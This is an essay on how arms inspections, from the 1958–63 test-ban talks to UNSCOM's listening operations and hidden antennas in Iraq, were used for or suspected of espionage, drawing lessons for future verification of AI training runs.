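# Espionage through arms inspections and what it predicts for AI monitoring

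## Arms inspections and why host states fear spying

In an arms inspection, inspectors enter a state's territory to check that it has given up, limited or never built certain weapons. That state is called the host state, and the body that sends the inspectors is the inspectorate. Inspectors need access to weapons plants, missile bases and laboratories, which are also the places that foreign intelligence services most want to see. Some inspections have been used for spying as well as for checking weapons. In other cases, a host has accused inspectors of spying without proving it, or has refused to let them in because it expected spies among them.

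An arms inspection usually starts with the host state declaring what it has and where. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visit the declared sites, measure the material, compare the buildings with their drawings and keep the sites under surveillance, often with cameras that run between visits. These checks, which the agency calls safeguards, are meant to ensure that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Inspectors may also wipe dust from surfaces for laboratory analysis, since a few particles can reveal undeclared work, and in some inspections they interview the engineers.

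A host that cheats will probably do so at a site it has not declared, and an inspectorate has few means of its own for finding one. The older system of safeguards concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones, including Iraq's. Baker notes that the IAEA depends partly on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give it. An inspectorate needs such tips, so it cannot simply keep its distance from intelligence agencies, even though they would like to know what its inspectors see.

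A host state's say over inspections depends on how they came about. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to disarm and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect and disarm it. Iraq accepted this as a condition of the ceasefire, under trade sanctions that the Council tied to its disarmament. IAEA safeguards rest on consent. All but ten states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspection by international officials as part of that agreement.

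From July 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and neither side claimed that its inspectors were neutral. The first director of the American inspection agency, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had been the US Army's attaché in Moscow, a post whose holders openly gather military information. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the agency's official history, presents this background as a qualification for the job. The host's main protection in such a scheme is its right to inspect in return.

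### Four routes from inspection to espionage

People use "spying" for several different things that can happen during an inspection. To separate them, suppose that inspectors are checking a pesticide plant that could also make nerve gas.

Authorised collection is intelligence gathering that the inspectorate approves for its own task. For example, a chief inspector might suspect that a site's managers are warned of each visit, so the team brings a radio receiver and listens for an order to move drums out through the back gate.

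Spillover is information from an approved inspection that is also useful for something outside its mandate. For example, an inspection's radio receiver may pick up traffic from a nearby air-defence battery as well as from the plant's guards. Anyone who reads the transcripts then learns how the battery communicates, even though nobody has broken a rule.

Covert collection is spying hidden inside an inspection without the inspectorate's knowledge. For example, the technician who installs a plant's monitoring camera might be a seconded inspector, meaning one whom a government has lent to the inspectorate and usually still pays. The technician could hide a transmitter in the camera housing without the chief inspector knowing.

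A leak occurs when someone passes confidential inspection information to a government or the public without authorisation. For example, a clerk at headquarters might copy an inspected plant's customer list and give it to an embassy. This can happen even if the inspection itself was entirely proper.

Only covert collection and leaks require somebody to deceive or disobey the inspectorate. Authorised collection may have a sound legal mandate, but that does little to reassure the host, which can see an antenna but not the chief inspector's instructions. The host cannot tell which recordings the team keeps, who translates them or where the copies go. This problem became acute in Iraq when UNSCOM began intercepting communications.

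Full consent in advance does not remove the problem either. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would have allowed each other to photograph their territory from the air. Moscow refused. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two officials of the Soviet foreign ministry, write in *Verification*, a history of Soviet policy, that the photographs would have shown where Soviet strategic sites were. The United States, then far ahead in atomic weapons, could have used them to aim a disarming first strike. This objection to spillover holds even if every photographer is honest.

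### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union had not always opposed inspections. In 1928 it proposed a draft treaty that provided for on-site inspection in cases of well-founded suspicion. American policy at the time, according to Kokeyev and Androsov, was to tolerate no inspection by foreign bodies. By the 1950s the two countries had switched positions. The Soviet Union was behind in nuclear arms, and its government did not want inspectors collecting intelligence on its arsenal while no disarmament was taking place.

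The quarrel became most serious over a ban on nuclear tests, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating in Geneva in October 1958. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but underground tests were harder to identify because a small one can look like an earthquake. In an oral history from ADST (2016), an association that records diplomats' recollections, an American participant explains that on-site inspection meant sending somebody to look when there was a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph".

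The number of inspections allowed each year became the main point of dispute. The standard American figure in the early 1960s was 20. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces this figure to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. According to a chronology in Time magazine, Moscow offered three in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies".

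In December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow two or three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban. He believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already hinted at accepting two to four. Dean maintained that the figure had been eight to ten. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of the American records, the two conversations in question took place without an interpreter.

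In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site. He also granted that a suspicious tremor might come from right beside a "highly sensitive defense installation". He called this a real problem but said he was confident that the two sides could arrange something. By April 1963 the West had lowered its demand to seven inspections. In a joint letter preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, compared that number with the Soviet offer of three and said the gap should not be impossible to close. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work.

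On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that the Soviet Union would no longer accept even one inspection. Harriman recorded in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared American assurances about espionage to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev answered that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

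The treaty the three powers signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, the only kind for which the West had insisted on inspectors.

No inspections took place under these proposals, so Khrushchev's prediction that inspectors would spy was never tested. The evidence on how reasonable it was is mixed. Kennedy denied any intention to spy, but Burr and Montford show that American policy owed a good deal to the belief that inspection would help open up Soviet society, a larger aim than identifying earthquakes. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on those talks records that in July 1962 the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, thought Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that Washington wanted to locate Soviet missiles.

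Khrushchev gave a plainer motive in his memoirs, writing that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." If that was the real fear, no promise about the inspectors' conduct could have removed it, because even an honest inspector who looked only where the treaty allowed might have learned that the Soviet Union was weaker than it seemed.

By 1987 the Soviet Union had reversed its position on inspections. Kokeyev and Androsov give two reasons. The country had reached rough nuclear parity with the United States around 1970, after which, they say, the old caution was outdated, and the new leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev abandoned that caution after taking over in 1985. Both men were serving officials with an interest in promoting the new policy, but events support their account. In September 1986, at a 35-nation conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union accepted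 automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory for the first time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place" for a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the Soviets surprised the Americans by agreeing and were willing to go further.

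American officials then began to worry too. Time reported in late summer 1987 that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies were resisting the American proposal because they feared the Soviets might accept it. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall." Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, acknowledged in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) that the prospect was dividing the American intelligence community. The United States cut back its demands. Under the treaty of December 1987, inspectors could visit only agreed kinds of site, and every team had an escort. When the Pentagon set up its inspection agency the next month, the charter provided for a deputy director for counterintelligence. Harahan records that the FBI director chose the deputy.

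So the fear was never peculiarly Soviet. American agencies discovered it as soon as they expected to be hosts.

### Why inspect AI development?

Governments may one day want limits on how anyone builds the most powerful AI systems, because they fear what such systems could do in cyberattacks, in war or outside human control. Rivals will not trust each other to keep to those limits without checking. Baker (2023) looked to nuclear arms control for lessons on how to check, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) begins with the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven. Daley's test case is an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any very large training run in advance and let the other monitor it.

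A training run produces an AI model. Developers start with an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, whose initial values are useless. Thousands of specialised chips in a data centre process text and other examples for weeks or months, and after each batch the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's output. The finished weights are the trained model. Developers usually train it further for particular skills, test it and release it to users, and chips must do more work to produce each answer. The chips and computing time needed for all this are called compute.

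Would-be inspectors focus on compute because it is bulky. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. It describes 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the emerging threshold for extra government scrutiny. If the trend continues, a single training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Few companies can pay for that, and few make the chips, so an inspectorate might be able to count chips roughly as the IAEA accounts for uranium.

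The comparison is limited because a chip count would give warning that somebody may be building something powerful but would not measure how powerful it is. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, and Daley points out that newer models can also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, with no new training run to declare.

An AI model's weights fit on a few storage drives. A spy who copies them has the model itself without having paid to train it, whereas a spy at a missile base can take away only knowledge about the missile. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates or its own disloyal staff.

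Host states' fear of spying is part of the case for having AI systems do the inspecting. They would read the data, look for violations and draft or issue the findings. A large data centre produces far more records than a human team could read, and a host might prefer software that reports only whether the host complied to a foreign officer who would remember everything else in the building. Daley accepts that automated analysis can let states verify more while intruding less, but says it also has drawbacks. The same analysis could work out from harmless-looking records how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. A system built years later might extract more from the stored data than anyone expected when the host handed it over. This kind of spillover would involve no antenna that the host could notice.

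## How intelligence services worked through the UN inspections in Iraq

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and every missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. UNSCOM would check the declaration and supervise the destruction of the weapons, and the IAEA would do the same for nuclear material with UNSCOM's help. Inspectors could visit the declared sites and any others that UNSCOM chose. In August 1991 another resolution allowed UNSCOM to fly over the whole country. David Kay, an American who led some of the first nuclear inspections, made full use of these powers. In the American television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (Frontline, 1999), he recalls arriving without notice at the gate of a military base and demanding access.

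The scheme depended on Iraq declaring its weapons truthfully, which it did not do. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM from 1991 to 1997, estimated in Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998) that Iraq had at first declared half of its Scud missiles and about 60% of its chemical weapons. It denied having a biological weapons programme. Its security forces kept moving what it had hidden, so the inspectors' right to enter any building was of little use until they knew which one to enter.

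American intelligence helped Kay find equipment that Iraq was hiding. In June 1991 satellites caught Iraqi crews loading giant metal discs onto tank transporters and driving them to another camp six miles away. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Washington sent Kay a coded message within hours, through the inspectors' base in Bahrain. The next day Iraq let his team into the first camp. The team went on to the second camp, where guards fired over one of its vehicles. It still photographed the discs, which were magnets for enriching uranium. Kay told Frontline he doubted that he would ever have found anything without satellite photographs and similar help.

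### Photographs from governments

UNSCOM began without national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception) or anyone trained to read aerial photographs. Ekeus wrote to governments to ask what they knew about Iraq's weapons, and he remembered only one reply to his first round of letters, from Washington. Scott Ritter, whom UNSCOM recruited that September, remembered about 35 replies, including a three-page memo from Israel.

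Ritter had been a US Marine intelligence officer and had inspected Soviet missile sites under the 1987 treaty. His boss from those inspections, a US Army colonel, hired him to set up UNSCOM's Information Assessment Unit. Ritter became a leading inspector and later the main public source on UNSCOM's dealings with intelligence agencies. He described the early arrangements in Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998), an interview he gave two months after resigning, before newspapers had reported any listening operation.

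The unit's first job was to handle photographs from a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane that began flying for UNSCOM in August 1991. The unit listed the places it wanted photographed, the State Department passed the list to the Pentagon, and an Air Force crew flew the mission from Taif in Saudi Arabia. The film went to Washington, where American interpreters studied it and prepared prints and a written report for UNSCOM. The United States paid for everything. It marked the prints secret and forbade inspectors to take them into Iraq. Ritter says he broke this rule many times because he needed the pictures to find the sites.

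These flights were authorised collection, since UNSCOM chose the targets, but they were certain to photograph sites unrelated to the inspections as well. American analysts saw the film first and could study any barracks or air-defence site beside a missile plant.

UNSCOM had less say over satellite pictures, which American officials showed to inspectors and then took back. Some of these briefings took place at Gateway, an office in Bahrain that the United States set up with Britain, Canada and Australia. At first the Americans showed the pictures only to their own nationals. Ritter says that Russian and French inspectors often saw them too after UNSCOM's staff threatened to do without Gateway. Gateway also helped to debrief returning inspection teams and, with UNSCOM's full agreement, sent the results to the four governments, whose analysts studied them at home and reported back to UNSCOM.

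Ritter adds that Russian, French and Chinese inspectors told their own governments about Gateway, and that those governments told Iraq, but he offers no evidence for this. He considered the secrecy a joke anyway, with the Iraqi embassy just across a lagoon from the office.

Ekeus said that much of the early intelligence from governments arrived in carefully prepared packages, slanted to steer UNSCOM in the direction the supplier wanted. His staff needed several years of inspections before they could judge such material properly. By then, he believed, UNSCOM knew more about Iraq than any single intelligence agency did, which, if true, would have made its own files worth spying on.

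The Allied officers who tried to disarm Germany after the First World War had been in a similar position. Their Inter-Allied Military Control Commission worked there from 1920 to 1927 under the Treaty of Versailles, which entitled them to go anywhere in the country as often as they liked. They had no intelligence service of their own, and German liaison officers accompanied their visits. They relied on informers and on whatever Allied governments chose to pass on to find hidden weapons. But they were openly officers of the victorious armies, whereas UNSCOM's inspectors went to Iraq as servants of the United Nations and so had a reputation for independence to lose.

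### American film in Israel

By 1994 Ritter was dissatisfied with the American analysis. American photo interpreters examined one fixed facility at a time, while UNSCOM was looking for missiles and documents that Iraq moved by truck. UNSCOM had already brought in some photo interpreters from other countries and obtained whole rolls of film for them. In *What UNSCOM Achieved*, an interview Frontline published with its documentary, Ritter says he asked for a few weeks alongside the American interpreters and their analysts, and that Washington refused because it would take too many people.

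Israel had photo interpreters with experience of hunting mobile targets, and it had information about Iraq that was not reaching UNSCOM. Ritter explains that Israel had been sending material to Washington to pass on, but it accumulated because American rules barred its release unless American sources could confirm it. Ritter began taking U-2 film to Israel in July 1995 with Ekeus's approval. He says that UNSCOM asked the US government for permission in writing before each trip and that Washington agreed each time.

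Barton Gellman, a Washington Post reporter who covered UNSCOM, described these sessions to Frontline. Ritter would show the Israelis a photograph of a building, and they might know who worked there or what cargo had gone in. In return, Gellman said, the Israelis saw American imagery. Iraq had fired missiles at Israel in 1991, and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor ten years earlier, so the imagery had obvious military uses. The exchange was another case of spillover, this time to a state that Iraq regarded as an enemy.

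UNSCOM gained from the arrangement. Late in 1995 the Israelis told Ritter that Iraq had dumped missile parts in the Tigris, and divers brought up dozens of gyroscopes. Israeli documents also helped force an Iraqi official to admit in 1995 that Iraq had developed biological weapons, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in JTA's *Israeli Intelligence Helped U.N. Obtain Iraqi Confession* (1998). Ritter says that without Israel, the inspectors would have run out of leads by the end of 1995. He also believes that the arrangement antagonised some officials in Washington, who disliked losing control over what UNSCOM knew.

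### Inspectors on loan

UNSCOM borrowed people as well as film. Ekeus cared far more about expertise than about a balance of nationalities, and experts on these weapons were scarce. Six or seven countries supplied almost all of the biologists. People who understood the design of nuclear weapons came from four governments, because China, the fifth acknowledged nuclear power, kept its specialists at home. China apparently feared losing secrets through its inspectors as much as Iraq feared losing them through inspections of its sites. Ekeus thought the reason was that experts who work together every day may guard their national secrets for a month or two, but then start comparing notes.

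Many of these people were seconded inspectors. Ewen Buchanan, a spokesman who joined UNSCOM in 1995, recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Ewen Buchanan* (2001) that he had come from outside the UN "like most of the people" there. The Pentagon paid Ritter for at least part of his service and considered him on loan, according to Shenon's New York Times story *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (1999). Ritter himself has said that the UN hired him full time after six months. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, later put its inspectors on the UN payroll.

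UNSCOM needed people who could interpret spy-plane photographs or plan a raid in hostile territory, so it was bound to recruit intelligence officers. Time reported in January 1999 that France, Britain and Russia had sent intelligence and weapons experts, and that the Russians included a senior KGB officer who had once served in New York. American officials acknowledged that the CIA had provided specialists for the teams, but insisted that no American inspector reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's own channels.

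Ritter went further in his 1999 book *Endgame*, writing that the CIA had been planning inspections with him since the spring of 1992. His partner was a senior officer he calls Moe Dobbs, from the CIA branch that organises covert action. Dobbs and his men drove vehicles, ran communications and arranged logistics. Ritter told Frontline that Ekeus knew who they were, although he and Ekeus never discussed it. He defended the arrangement by saying that such people took orders only from Ekeus while they worked for UNSCOM. Ritter is the only source for the detailed account of Dobbs.

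Ritter also raised a more serious suspicion, that the CIA may have timed an inspection to help a coup against Saddam Hussein. In June 1996 an UNSCOM team tried to enter compounds of the Republican Guard, an elite force, and Iraqi troops held it off for several days. Ritter says nine of the team's members were CIA paramilitary officers. The coup failed that same month, and some of the plotters belonged to units the team had been trying to inspect. Ritter conceded there was "no proof" of Dobbs's involvement, only a set of coincidences.

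Ritter's claim about the coup remains unproven. The units that guarded Saddam Hussein also hid his weapons, so inspectors and plotters had separate reasons to be interested in the same barracks, which makes the coincidences weaker evidence than they seem. A White House spokesman, David Leavy, denied in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* that intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used in any effort to change the regime.

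On another occasion, Ritter says, he came across suspicious activity that he believed someone was carrying out for the United States. He took it to Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, who supposedly advised him to "stop digging" because he was straying into national security and could get in trouble with the FBI. Ritter did not tell Frontline what the activity was, so it is unclear whether he had found covert collection or an approved operation that his superiors had kept him out of.

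### Two listening operations

Between January and March 1999, American newspapers described two operations in which the United States had used UNSCOM's equipment or cover to intercept Iraqi communications. UNSCOM had approved one, which came under new control in 1998, and by all published accounts knew nothing about the other. Readers have often mistaken the two for a single operation because both used hidden equipment and sent intercepts to American intelligence.

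| | Scanners, 1996–97 | Black boxes, from March 1998 | Antennas in the camera system, from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved it | Ekeus | UNSCOM requested it, according to the US government; its new chairman denied handing over control | Nobody at UNSCOM, according to the Washington Post's sources |
| Who held the raw recordings | Inspectors, then analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States | The US National Security Agency | US intelligence |
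| What UNSCOM got back | Transcripts, including complete ones from Israel | Edited transcripts for the chairman and his deputy | Nothing |
| Route | Authorised collection with spillover | Authorised collection with spillover, and possibly covert collection | Covert collection |
| US response in 1999 | Officials confirmed it | Officials confirmed it | No confirmation or specific denial |

### Scanners in backpacks

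In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a general and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. He described how Iraq hid its weapons and named the organizations responsible, mainly the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, so UNSCOM now knew whose conversations it wanted to listen to.

*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), published in the *Washington Post* on 8 January 1999, gives the fullest account of what happened next. It relies mostly on unnamed American and UN officials. On a trip to Israel in 1995, Ritter suggested that Israeli intelligence lend UNSCOM commercial scanners and tape recorders. Ekeus approved "special collection missions" with this equipment in 1996. Inspectors carried it around Iraq (in backpacks, according to *Time*) and worked out which radio frequencies the security forces used.

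Some of the recorded messages warned weapons plants that inspectors were on their way or told the staff what to hide. Iraq had encrypted much of the traffic and UNSCOM could not decode it, so it sent the tapes by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States. By the time a transcript came back, the inspection was over, so the tapes were useful mainly for learning how Iraq usually concealed things.

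Two days earlier, sources had told the Boston Globe (Lynch, 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*) that the United States supplied the scanners, but Time and the Post both report that they came from Israel. The Globe's sources also said that inspectors could listen to radios and mobile phones from their Baghdad headquarters. Officials told the Post, however, that inspectors never had Iraqi communications in real time. Both statements about listening could be partly true if some of the traffic was unencrypted.

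Lynch and the Post agree that UNSCOM ran the operation in this period. Ekeus told Lynch that UN inspectors, not the United States, had controlled it. Ritter replied "Hell, no" when asked whether the Americans were in charge at that stage.

It was obvious from the start that the scanners would also pick up communications about protecting Saddam Hussein, because the same people guarded him and the weapons and used the same encrypted frequencies for both. Ekeus says he told members of the Security Council early in 1997, when the scanners had been in use for about a year, that tracking weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

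Ritter told Lynch that if his team learned anything about Saddam Hussein's personal safety, "we would dump it." But UNSCOM could discard only its own copy of the tapes. Analysts in three countries also had copies, and at least two of those countries wanted Saddam Hussein removed.

Ekeus said that inspectors signed a contract promising never to tell their governments or the public what they found. The contract protected against leaks by individuals but did not cover material that UNSCOM itself had decided to share. Ritter told the French newspaper Libération that UNSCOM had agreements to trade its information for intelligence from five countries, including the United States, according to The Irish Times' *Air raids killed Iraqi officials, says US*. France and Russia, both members of the Security Council, which UNSCOM worked for, were not among the five.

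### The American takeover

Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, replaced Ekeus in the summer of 1997. By the end of that year, Butler and his colleagues feared what would happen to the inspectors carrying the scanners if Iraqi guards searched their bags. According to Time, British analysts had also tired of sifting through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99% of it useless.

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. American officials said they did so to protect the inspectors. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to gain sole control of the intelligence. Both explanations could be true, since a system that was safer for the inspectors could also be one that Washington controlled.

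The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, supplied automatic receivers that the press called black boxes. Time reported that agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and planted them inside ordinary-looking objects. Each box followed only the Iraqi frequencies that interested the NSA. It relayed what it picked up to a satellite link in a neighbouring country, which sent it on to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland. Computers there searched the conversations for key words and filtered out irrelevant talk, and analysts decoded and translated the rest.

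UNSCOM received tear-line transcripts, named for the line in an intelligence report that separates the part outsiders may read, printed below it, so that an officer can detach that part from the rest. Washington allowed only Butler and Duelfer to see the transcripts. Officials said they excluded Ritter, who had proposed the whole operation, because he had married a Russian and because the US Justice Department was investigating an allegation that he had improperly given classified information to Israel. Ritter replied to the allegation that Washington had approved everything he did there.

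Under the old arrangement, an inspector switched on the scanner and carried the tape away. UNSCOM knew that the tape existed, roughly what was on it and who had received it. It could send tapes to more than one country, and Unit 8200, the Israeli decoding service, returned full transcripts. Under the new arrangement, the NSA decided which frequencies to record, which words to search for and which passages to send back. UNSCOM had no recording of its own to check for useful messages lost at any of these stages.

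Officials told the reporters Lippman and Gellman that Washington had given UNSCOM everything relevant to disarmament, but the two pointed out that UNSCOM could not know whether this was true. Some UNSCOM staff thought the NSA was being slow on purpose to avoid revealing how good its system was. UNSCOM grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for its officials to visit Fort Meade and inspect the raw material. The visitors could check an edited transcript against its recording, but they could hardly tell whether other recordings existed.

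Automation did not require any of this, since the boxes could have sent a second copy to UNSCOM or kept a log of the frequencies they had followed. Before automation, an inspector had physically held the tape, and that was the only point at which UNSCOM was sure to know what somebody had collected. Automation removed the inspector, and Washington chose not to give UNSCOM another sure way of knowing.

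This makes the boxes hard to classify. UNSCOM had agreed to interception aimed at Iraq's concealment of weapons, but it did not control the list of frequencies to be intercepted. If the NSA followed only the channels that the concealment units used, anything else it learned was spillover. If it also added channels for its own purposes, that part was covert collection using approved equipment.

Ritter complained that the Americans had not once briefed UNSCOM on the results by the time he resigned in August 1998. American officials replied that they had cut off Ritter personally, not UNSCOM. His testimony cannot show which account is right, because he would no longer have seen the transcripts.

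On 6 January 1999 the Post and the Globe reported that UNSCOM had helped American espionage. The office of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, replied that day that he had only rumours and "no evidence of any kind", and that supervising UNSCOM was the Security Council's job (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999). His spokesman softened that position the next day, according to the New York Times report *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999).

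It is plausible that Annan did not know. UNSCOM did not report to him, and even the 21 commissioners who nominally sat above its staff met twice a year and knew little about daily work. Ritter says they had no operational role apart from giving some early advice on destroying chemical weapons. Only the chairman, his American deputy and a few others therefore knew about the most sensitive work.

Butler issued a broader denial, telling reporters that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody. He called it "completely false" that he had let the Americans run an intelligence operation inside his organisation, though Ritter says Butler approved the takeover. His denial makes more sense as a claim about the operation's purpose and who controlled it than as a claim that he was unaware of the equipment, since by the officials' account he was one of two people at UNSCOM who received the intelligence it produced.

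American spokesmen also chose their words carefully. James Rubin of the State Department said that, as he understood it, the United States had never worked with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime." *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), another Post article, observed that this wording did not rule out an operation that was meant to find weapons but also produced other kinds of information.

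Within a day, US officials confirmed such an interception operation to rebut the claim that they had misused UNSCOM. The administration said it had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, and that UN resolutions called on states to help in this way. An exasperated White House aide told Time, "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq." Officials admitted keeping intercepts unrelated to UNSCOM's work, which they described as a bonus.

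Officials played down the value of the extra intelligence, telling the Post that the material they had kept was of little use in the campaign against Saddam Hussein's government. Time's sources conceded that it could help to track Saddam's security team and provide details on possible bombing targets, but said it had helped only moderately. Outsiders cannot check either assessment. Accounts differ on when the listening stopped. Time reported that the inspectors carried the devices out in their baggage in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, while the Post found signs that the monitoring had continued afterwards.

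### Antennas in the camera system

UNSCOM searched for hidden weapons and also watched factories that could make new ones. At first its cameras ran on batteries and recorded onto tape, and somebody had to drive to each site to change both. UNSCOM wanted to watch live pictures in Baghdad instead. The United States offered to build a chain of radio relay towers to carry the signal.

In his Yale interview of February 1998, Ekeus called the Baghdad centre "a beautiful outfit." He described a round room full of television screens, from which his staff could observe places they had no time to visit. He said Iraqi intelligence was constantly trying to eavesdrop on the building, and that UNSCOM had fitted it with special rooms where people could speak freely.

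On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had been using the relay system for its own eavesdropping since 1996. The technicians who installed and maintained the equipment were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in it. The antennas picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured units. At least two more technicians, whom the US government had lent to UNSCOM to run the cameras, worked for the CIA.

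Arms Control Today distinguished this from the operation that officials had confirmed in January. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reported that the Americans had acted without UNSCOM's knowledge and had designed the system to gather information unrelated to the commission's mandate. Gellman, who had reported on the operation for the Post, compared the relays to a Trojan horse. He told Frontline that the Americans learned a lot about Iraq's military, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons.

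The method suited the circumstances because Iraq expected to see UNSCOM's towers and knew that they transmitted signals. UNSCOM had wanted the system, and the people who built it for UNSCOM also maintained it, so nobody else had much reason to open the housings.

The evidence for this operation is weaker than for the scanners and black boxes. The Post cited documents and unnamed government officials. Frontline introduced the affair as one of Ritter's stories, but he was evidently not the Post's only source. White House and State Department spokesmen declined to discuss the details. Leavy said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been unaware of the operation. Time's *Spies Will Be Spies* called the operation Washington's "solo espionage" and distinguished it from the help that UNSCOM had accepted. No American official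 confirmed the operation on the record in these accounts, so the espionage is reported but not proven.

Ekeus, Butler and Annan all said they had known nothing about it. Annan said he would have preferred everyone working under the UN's name to concentrate on disarmament. Butler told Frontline that it was wrong "if that happened". Ekeus, who had approved the scanners and accepted help from several intelligence services, called the antennas a fatal lack of judgment by whoever had ordered them.

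## Did spying end the inspections in Iraq?

The Washington Post reported on the antennas in March 1999, eleven weeks after UN weapons inspectors last worked in Iraq and seven months after Iraq stopped the searches for weapons. The newspaper reports therefore cannot have caused the break, but the spying itself might have, if Iraq already knew or suspected enough about it.

The dates below come from Frontline's documentary, Arms Control Today and *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025), a study of why threats against Iraq succeeded or failed. Pauly draws on recordings that Saddam Hussein made of his own meetings and that the invading forces captured in 2003.

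| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1991 | Iraqi forces hold Kay's team in a Baghdad car park for four days after it finds plans for a nuclear weapon |
| Summer 1992 | Iraq keeps inspectors out of its agriculture ministry; they leave after a man tries to stab one of them |
| November 1993 | Iraq accepts long-term monitoring of its factories |
| August 1995 | Hussein Kamel defects, and Iraq hands over hidden documents |
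| Autumn 1997 | Iraq accuses American inspectors of spying and expels them; Butler withdraws the others; all return after Russia intervenes |
| January–February 1998 | Iraq blocks a team led by Ritter and calls him a spy; Annan negotiates a deal that limits access to sensitive sites |
| 5 August 1998 | Iraq bans weapons inspections |
| 31 October 1998 | Iraq bans monitoring as well |
| 14 November 1998 | Iraq promises to cooperate again, under threat of attack |
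| 16–19 December 1998 | The inspectors leave, and the United States and Britain bomb Iraq in Operation Desert Fox |
| 6 January 1999 | American newspapers report that UNSCOM helped American espionage |
| 2 March 1999 | The Washington Post reports the hidden antennas |

UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, just before the bombing, though people often say that Iraq threw them out. Iraq had repeatedly stopped their work before then, and it refused to let them back afterwards.

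### What Iraq knew before the newspapers did

Iraq had been calling inspectors spies for more than a year before the press reports, and it had ways of finding out what they were doing. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said in Frontline's interview collection *Who Killed UNSCOM?* that Iraq had two informers inside the IAEA. He also said that when UNSCOM was questioning Hussein Kamel in Jordan, Kamel recognised one of his own former agents in the room and threw him out. Iraqi intelligence also intercepted some of the inspectors' phone calls and faxes, and by early 1998 it had learned of UNSCOM's dealings with Israel.

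None of this shows that Iraq knew about the scanners or the antennas. In the recorded meetings that Pauly quotes, Saddam Hussein and his advisers complained mostly about sanctions. Some of them suspected that inspectors kept raising new questions to keep drawing high UN salaries. But Pauly selected these passages for a book about threats and promises, so they are not a fair sample of what worried Iraq's leaders.

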